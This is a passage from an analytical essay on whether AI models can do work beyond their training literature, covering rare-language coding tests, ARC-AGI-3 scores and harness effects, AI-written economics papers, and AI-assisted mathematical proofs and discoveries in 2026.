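The models could also use familiar languages other than Python to generate code. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems using JavaScript and 79 using Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 using JavaScript and 55 using Rust. But Python, JavaScript and Rust are all familiar to the models and convenient for this kind of work, with named variables and functions. To separate familiarity from convenience, researchers could have an agent use a new language as convenient as Python.

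### Advice and working code

To test whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of generating the code, Sharma and colleagues gave them written advice drawn from Opus 4.6's successful session, such as to treat Python as a compiler and store numbers digit by digit. In another condition, they also got some helper code from the stronger agents, but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the weaker agents solved.

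| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped the weaker agents, so they must have lacked something other than the idea. The helper code for Brainfuck did a large part of the work, including decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, so it is not surprising that two of the agents could then solve many more problems.

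The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The code there was only a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run theirs through an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64. Perhaps it learned the language's rules more easily from Python code that implements them than from a manual. If so, a familiar language again made an unfamiliar one easier to use.

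The agents may have seen some Brainfuck in training, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were completely new to the models. In a public collection of code, the researchers found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and about one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. But they wrote the hidden tests themselves, and whatever the models had seen was evidently not enough for the models to write the programs unaided.

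### Games without instructions

The rare languages come with a manual, so an agent never has to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit cofounded by the AI researcher François Chollet, tests that ability with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games it released in March 2026. In its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 gives no examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, can press a few keys or click on squares, and must find out what these actions do and how to win.

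*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test of 135 games. Their designers avoided words, numbers and recognizable pictures, so a player can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs, not just on whether the player wins. For each level,

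$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a typical person who completed the level. Twice as many actions as the person gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first three levels, with as few actions as the person, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game. With twice as many actions, it scores 10%.

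Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person, when finishing the level would earn it at most 4%. A very low score could therefore mean either that the model couldn't work out the level or that it only needed more actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can spend any amount of time planning each move.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

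### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

Scores on the semi-private games rose extremely quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

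The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, the Standard harness passes on notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long games so the model can keep using what it has learned.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained why this might matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past moves and short notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look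 back at no more than about 42 pictures.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed a larger difference between the two kinds of harness.

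Memory had a greater effect than additional reasoning. At medium reasoning, Astra scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning was switched off. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the benefit probably came mostly from a better record of the game so far.

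The model also mattered. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The often-quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% combines this improvement with the effect of changing the harness.

The foundation had good reasons for keeping its harness simple. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built while looking at three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% may reflect the strategy that people built into the software. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, since keeping a record of the model's own reasoning isn't a strategy for any particular game.

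Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Five months earlier, the foundation's paper had described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as still far out of reach, but that description concerned adaptation that leads to major innovations, which goes beyond winning these games.

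### The open competition

The foundation also runs a competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't use the largest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The best score the year before was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal also reports that a newer commercial model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a Provider Adapter.

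*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which is built on a smaller, open model from the Qwen family. In the games, each agent tries a few actions to test an idea about the rules, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed, which ideas it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. The files remain when the model's memory is full. On the competition's public leaderboards, the system scored 75.56% for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes these scores to many separate improvements rather than to any single one.

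Competition scores also partly reflect the work of the people who designed the systems. For example, ARC Prize describes an entry from an earlier round whose fixed rules made it favour clicking small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. Those rules draw on a person's knowledge of how games usually work.

### Did practice on similar games cause the gains?

The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles has inflated scores on its two older tests. Its best evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles. The prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, so the model must have seen ARC material in training. The example doesn't show how much this helped.

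Even without access to the secret puzzles, a developer can train a model on millions of puzzles that the model has generated itself, and some of these will probably closely resemble the secret ones. The winners of the 2025 competition openly used a small model trained on artificial puzzles, but they scored 24%, so this training didn't solve the test by itself.

ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice less useful. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions. But the format is public, so a developer could still have a model invent thousands of games with coloured squares and practise on them, and the semi-private scores can't rule this out.

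Practice on similar games can't directly explain the effect of changing only the harness, because the model's weights stayed the same. Another harness had an even larger effect. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan their moves (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

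These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. The games were public, so the designers could look at them, and when a model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But this can hardly explain the whole increase from 13% to 95%. By July, existing models could evidently solve most of the public games, and much of this ability did not show in their scores with the official harness.

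Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness could come from a better general model, practice on games, or training in how to keep useful notes. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. That suggests some general skill at new games, but the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about the original. A fairer test would compare Sol and Astra on new games in a completely different format. If most of Astra's advantage disappeared there, practice on the ARC format would be the most likely explanation.

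### Adapting or translating

Models may now adapt to unfamiliar tasks, or they may translate these tasks into something familiar and solve that instead. The results support both descriptions. The generated Brainfuck is clearly a kind of translation, and the successful systems for ARC-AGI-3 do something similar. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

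Translation can also go badly wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 recorded games from the spring, reported that models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball to destroy bricks, and scored zero. In another game, Opus 4.7 played as if a click moved its character. The first level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter, and the model completed it in 37 actions. It made the same mistake on the next level, where the player has to push shapes into place, and never recovered.

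Some of these failures may have come from the harness, which kept deleting the models' reasoning. Without a record of why it adopted a theory, a model will have more trouble detecting that the evidence now contradicts it.

The successful translations differ from the failed ones mainly in what the models translated into. Translating a game into Breakout brought in Breakout's rules, which were wrong for that game. Python has no rules about what happens when a player clicks on a blue square, so a model has to learn them by playing and can then write them down. Python is also familiar to the models, and it can describe a new game as well as it can describe Breakout.

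This makes the two descriptions less opposed than they seem. People adapt in the same way when they explain a new card game by comparing it with one they know, or write a program in C and let a compiler turn it into machine code. But the models' success depended heavily on a familiar language. Without one, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, about a third as many as it could solve with Python.

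People have written very little about Brainfuck, but the strongest agents used Python, compilers and testing, which people have written an enormous amount about. If accuracy depends on how much people have written about a subject, what matters may be the amount of text about methods that work on the task, as the study of influential training documents also suggested for arithmetic.

The claim that models can only recombine what people wrote is harder to test here, because a Python program that describes a new game is arguably a recombination of familiar commands. If so, recombination was enough to learn the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, in fewer moves than a typical human tester needed.

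## Research that goes beyond the published literature

Research is a harder test of whether models can get beyond what people have written, because nobody has the answer yet. People who design games or write programming tests already know how to solve them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Economics papers by AI agents got better ratings on subjects that economists had already written a lot about, while other models proved famous conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades.

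### Economics papers in crowded and empty areas

Zampa wanted to find out whether AI agents do better research where there is more to build on, so he developed his measure of how crowded a paper's part of the literature is. The agents' papers come from Autonomous Policy Evaluation, a University of Zurich project in which agents download public data, estimate the effect of a policy and write the whole paper without human help. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then compares papers two at a time and picks the better one. The comparisons include human-written papers from leading economics journals.

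In April 2026 Zampa collected the results of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743, and the AI papers 1263. On the usual Elo scale, a 480-point gap means the human paper should win about 94% of the time. Zampa also used a "conservative" score, which is a paper's estimated quality minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate, so that a paper can't rank high after a few lucky wins.

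To relate these scores to crowding, he estimated

$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta Z_i+\gamma\,\text{AI}_i+\delta Q_i+\lambda M_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

Y is a paper's score and Z is how crowded its area is, in standard deviations. AI is 1 for an AI paper and 0 for a human one. Q is the share of the paper's matches that were against AI papers, and M is its number of matches. Without Q, a paper matched against weak opponents would look better than it was. β is the change in score for each extra standard deviation of crowding. The table gives β for all 969 papers with recorded matches, then for AI and human papers separately, with 95% confidence intervals.

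| Papers | Elo points | Conservative score |
|---|---|---|
| All 969 | 35.8 (0.2 to 71.3) | 0.78 (−0.22 to 1.78) |
| 928 by AI | 45.0 (6.9 to 83.1) | 1.20 (0.15 to 2.26) |
| 41 by people | 10.8 (−34.3 to 56.0) | 0.27 (−0.74 to 1.28) |

AI papers tend to do better where crowding is higher. The estimated effect is positive under all six settings of the density measure, ranging from about 33 to 95 Elo points, but it is modest. An AI paper 45 points ahead of another should win about 56% of their matches, and closing the average gap between AI and human papers would take more than ten standard deviations of crowding.

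It is much less clear that crowding matters only for AI papers. The interval for human papers includes 45 points, so their true slope could be as steep as the AI papers'. Zampa tested the difference between the slopes in a regression on all the papers. It was significant for the conservative score, at 3.26 (0.27 to 6.25), but not for Elo, at 71.5 (−35.0 to 178.1). The significant result seems to depend on the assumption that the number and kind of opponents affect AI and human papers equally. In the separate regressions, which don't make that assumption, the slopes for the conservative score differ by only 0.93, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5.

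The judge, also a language model, may have given higher scores to papers on familiar subjects. It was instructed to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which should have favoured less crowded areas, but it may not have followed that instruction well. Zampa points out that a judge biased towards familiar subjects should also have favoured human papers in crowded areas. This is a weak check because there were only 41 human papers, all from top journals, and the judge may have seen some of them in training.

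Zampa measured crowding from abstracts alone. An abstract about fishing subsidies in a small country may have few close neighbours without containing any new idea, so an uncrowded area isn't necessarily novel. Economists also tend to write about subjects with good public data. The agents could use only public data, so they may have had better data to analyse on crowded subjects, as well as more text to learn from. The results fit the coverage version of the dependence claim, but they can't be used to separate these explanations.

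### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are better evidence about whether a model can produce something new, because experts can compare each proof with earlier attempts. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which points must be coloured according to rules. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. For example, B might have to be green if A is red, blue if A is green, and red if A is blue. If all the rules can hold at once, one can easily solve the puzzle by trying each colour at A and following the rules from point to point. But if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, nobody knows in advance which ones. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can.

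Hardness proofs of this kind usually encode each choice of colour as a string of bits, so that a test can detect a bad string by reading only a few bits. The standard long code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour. With three colours there are 8 such questions, and with 20 there are more than a million. A later short code keeps only some of the questions. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof OpenAI released in October uses neither of these, but a code of its own, built by "some crazy recursive construction". She still thinks there may be a proof with a different code that experts would find natural.

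The proof also borrows a lot. Testing a code against noise was already an established strategy. Moshkovitz complained of "lots of name dropping of previous work", with no explanation of why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and she found many of the citations irrelevant. She sent this first impression in text messages on the night of the release, but few people are better placed to recognize a familiar code. A Lean check shows that the proof is correct, but it doesn't test whether the ideas are new.

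Mathematicians were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper on a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, in which up to four colours at one point can go with the same colour at another. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also depends on a new code, and Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. Since the rumours came before the MIT paper, the model probably didn't get its idea from that paper. But earlier research may have brought the problem within reach of both the model and the mathematicians.

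In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits, given a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. In the same release, OpenAI's model found that it could, which Aaronson says is the opposite of what most people in the field expected. The release also includes a faster way to multiply matrices that takes a completely different approach from the previous record. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models' output reflects the central tendency of what people have written.

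### Two assumptions that turned out to be false

The result that most clearly contradicted expert opinion appeared a day earlier. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, which a program can do in about n² steps after sorting the numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, which takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

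Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. Even with no extra overhead, the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers. But a great many papers had relied on the assumption that no such gain was possible.

Vassilevska Williams says in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two of them then simplified and strengthened. The proof refutes a common belief, so the model didn't just repeat the majority view, but it may still have reached the result by combining known methods. Comparing the proof with earlier algorithms would show how much of the method is new.

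### What the Riemann proof took from earlier work

Mathematicians can already trace some of the ideas in Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis to earlier work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, who proved a simpler version of the hypothesis for polynomial equations in finite number systems.

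Stepanov limited the number of solutions by using a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated zeros as often as they repeat. If every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 10 solutions. The repetition, or multiplicity, makes the limit strong. Mathematicians normally detect it by differentiating the polynomial, because a repeated zero is also a zero of the derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method didn't carry over to the original problem.

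The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over primes and their powers up to X. If X is a million, the chain has a thousand lifts. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both old, but using a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity appears to be new.

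Much of the rest comes from the literature. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote after a very early look that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a working guide that lists the published results the proof uses. The guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which follow from known theorems, and one main inequality about sums over prime powers. It doesn't yet include a readable proof of that inequality, and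 anything new is most likely to be in that proof.

The proof built partly on mathematics that a model had written weeks earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls this remark and concludes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it offers ideas for other fields. Its length is a poor guide to that, though, because five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines in about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems.

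How much of the credit belongs to the model is also uncertain. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge chose the simpler problem whose ideas they combined, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence about what an expert and a model can do together. OpenAI's October results are better evidence about models alone, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres's digest.

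In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compares the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. There are about 10⁴⁴⁷³ ways to fill a single page with 3,200 characters from a 25-character alphabet, so almost all the work in such a library is finding the right book. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that the wording unintentionally made Alpöge's role sound too passive.

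### Record curves from a technique of 2006

New results can come from existing methods. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + 17, and number theorists look for solutions in whole numbers and fractions. Two solutions can produce a third. For example, the line through (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets this curve again at (4, 9). The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 2.

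Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, but they went beyond the literature by finding record curves that nobody had written down before. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit, and searching for more examples can't show that they do.

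This case fits the coverage version well, because the models made progress where people had already explained what to do. It also shows why new results are weak evidence for or against the limit version unless someone examines how the models got them.

### An enzyme that others may have found first

In biology, it can be hard even to establish that a result is new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours (about 20,000 agent-hours in total) and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

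Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

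The two groups may have found the same thing independently. DNA databases are public, and anyone who searches them for relatives of CRISPR could find the same genes, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. The agents' complete instructions would show how much people had steered them, and comparing dates could show whether the Copenhagen work was available early enough to be in the model's training data.

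Searching journals wouldn't settle the question, because the earlier work was unpublished. With a theorem, people can at least check the proof and compare it with other proofs. Here, the finding is that certain genes are worth attention, and a short hint from someone who already knew this could supply most of it.

### What experts say to one another

The enzyme dispute is relevant to Collins and Thorne's argument about where new knowledge starts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they hold that scientists at the frontier depend on conversation within small groups of experts and only ever publish part of what they know. Models learn mainly from written work, so they should be reliable on settled science and unreliable on science that is still being worked out.

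Their main example comes from a study in which Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper was by a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it "professionally done", but they all chose to ignore it. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, and they recognized the style of a familiar kind of crank paper. A model that had only the text would find it harder to know that nobody in the field took such papers seriously.

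Collins and Thorne also argue that when models improve on a trick question, it is usually because people have since written about it or developers have corrected the answer by hand. They cite a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about prizes behind doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and models solved about a year later. Their explanation may be right for a puzzle that spread online, but it can't explain the autumn proofs, because nobody had written a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to learn.

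Collins and Thorne make an exception that might cover mathematics. In what they call hypernormal science, researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They say such work is limited by time and resources and doesn't need creativity, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to it. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but if Moshkovitz is right about the new code, work in mathematics can still require creativity. The elliptic-curve records are a much better example of hypernormal work. So is the search for enzymes, since Collins and Thorne's own example is molecular biology.

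The Riemann proof fits their argument better than it first seems to, because over weeks of conversation Alpöge could give Claude the kind of judgement that rarely appears in print, such as which simpler problem was worth studying. The Copenhagen team had likewise shared unpublished ideas with a model. Models may not have access to experts' informal conversations with each other, but experts now type some of what they would say there into chats, and a model can use that information within the chat even if developers never train on it.

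OpenAI's single-prompt results are harder to reconcile with their argument. In at least some areas of mathematics, the published record must contain enough for a model to find a proof. However, the way the model wrote the Unique Games paper does suggest a lack of contact with experts. Someone who had discussed the problem with colleagues would have expected them to ask how the proof gets around the impossibility results. Conversation may matter more for explaining a proof and choosing a problem than for finding the proof.

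### Do checkable answers explain the difference?

The most obvious reason models have gone further in mathematics than in economics is that a computer can check a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Developers can reward models for correct proofs in training, and a model can also use the checker while it works. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can divide a problem into small parts, solve them separately and combine the solutions without worrying that one is wrong.

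A reliable checker also makes rare successes useful. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at a problem is correct. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about one correct answer, and a perfect checker will identify it. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers will also approve about 100 of them, so an approved answer has only about a 1% chance of being correct.

Economics has no such checker for its main claims. A program can confirm that the code runs and that the numbers in a table match the data, but not that a change in the minimum wage caused a change in employment, because nobody can observe the same place in the same year without the new wage. The agents in Zampa's study therefore had to convince another language model, and nobody could prove that either was right.

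Checking isn't automatic in mathematics either, because someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it does. Lean's mathematical library already contained a human-written statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof matched it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in October that only about 42% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release had formal proofs, and that some of those proofs seemed to show less than the papers claimed. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, thought that several papers in his field were too vague to count as proofs.

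We would expect this unevenness if checking matters, but nobody has yet shown that the papers with formal proofs are more original than the others. The elliptic-curve records suggest that checking isn't enough to produce new methods. A computer can confirm that a set of solutions is independent, but the searches still relied on a technique from 2006.

The comparison between the fields is also unfair in other ways. The economics papers date from no later than April 2026, while the autumn proofs came from newer, unreleased models. Zampa averaged over nearly a thousand papers, good and bad, whereas the famous proofs are the best results of an unknown number of attempts. An average can rise with the amount of literature even if a few excellent results come from areas with very little literature. The proofs are therefore much stronger evidence against the limit version of the dependence claim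 than against the coverage version.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Researchers could test part of this by giving one model a fixed list of open mathematical problems, with the same number of attempts at each, and measuring how much has been published on closely related problems. They would also have to publish the failures. If the model did better on problems with more related literature, even though a computer checked every answer, checkability would not remove the dependence on earlier writing. If it didn't, they could repeat the experiment with economics research questions, judged by people, to see whether the dependence returned.
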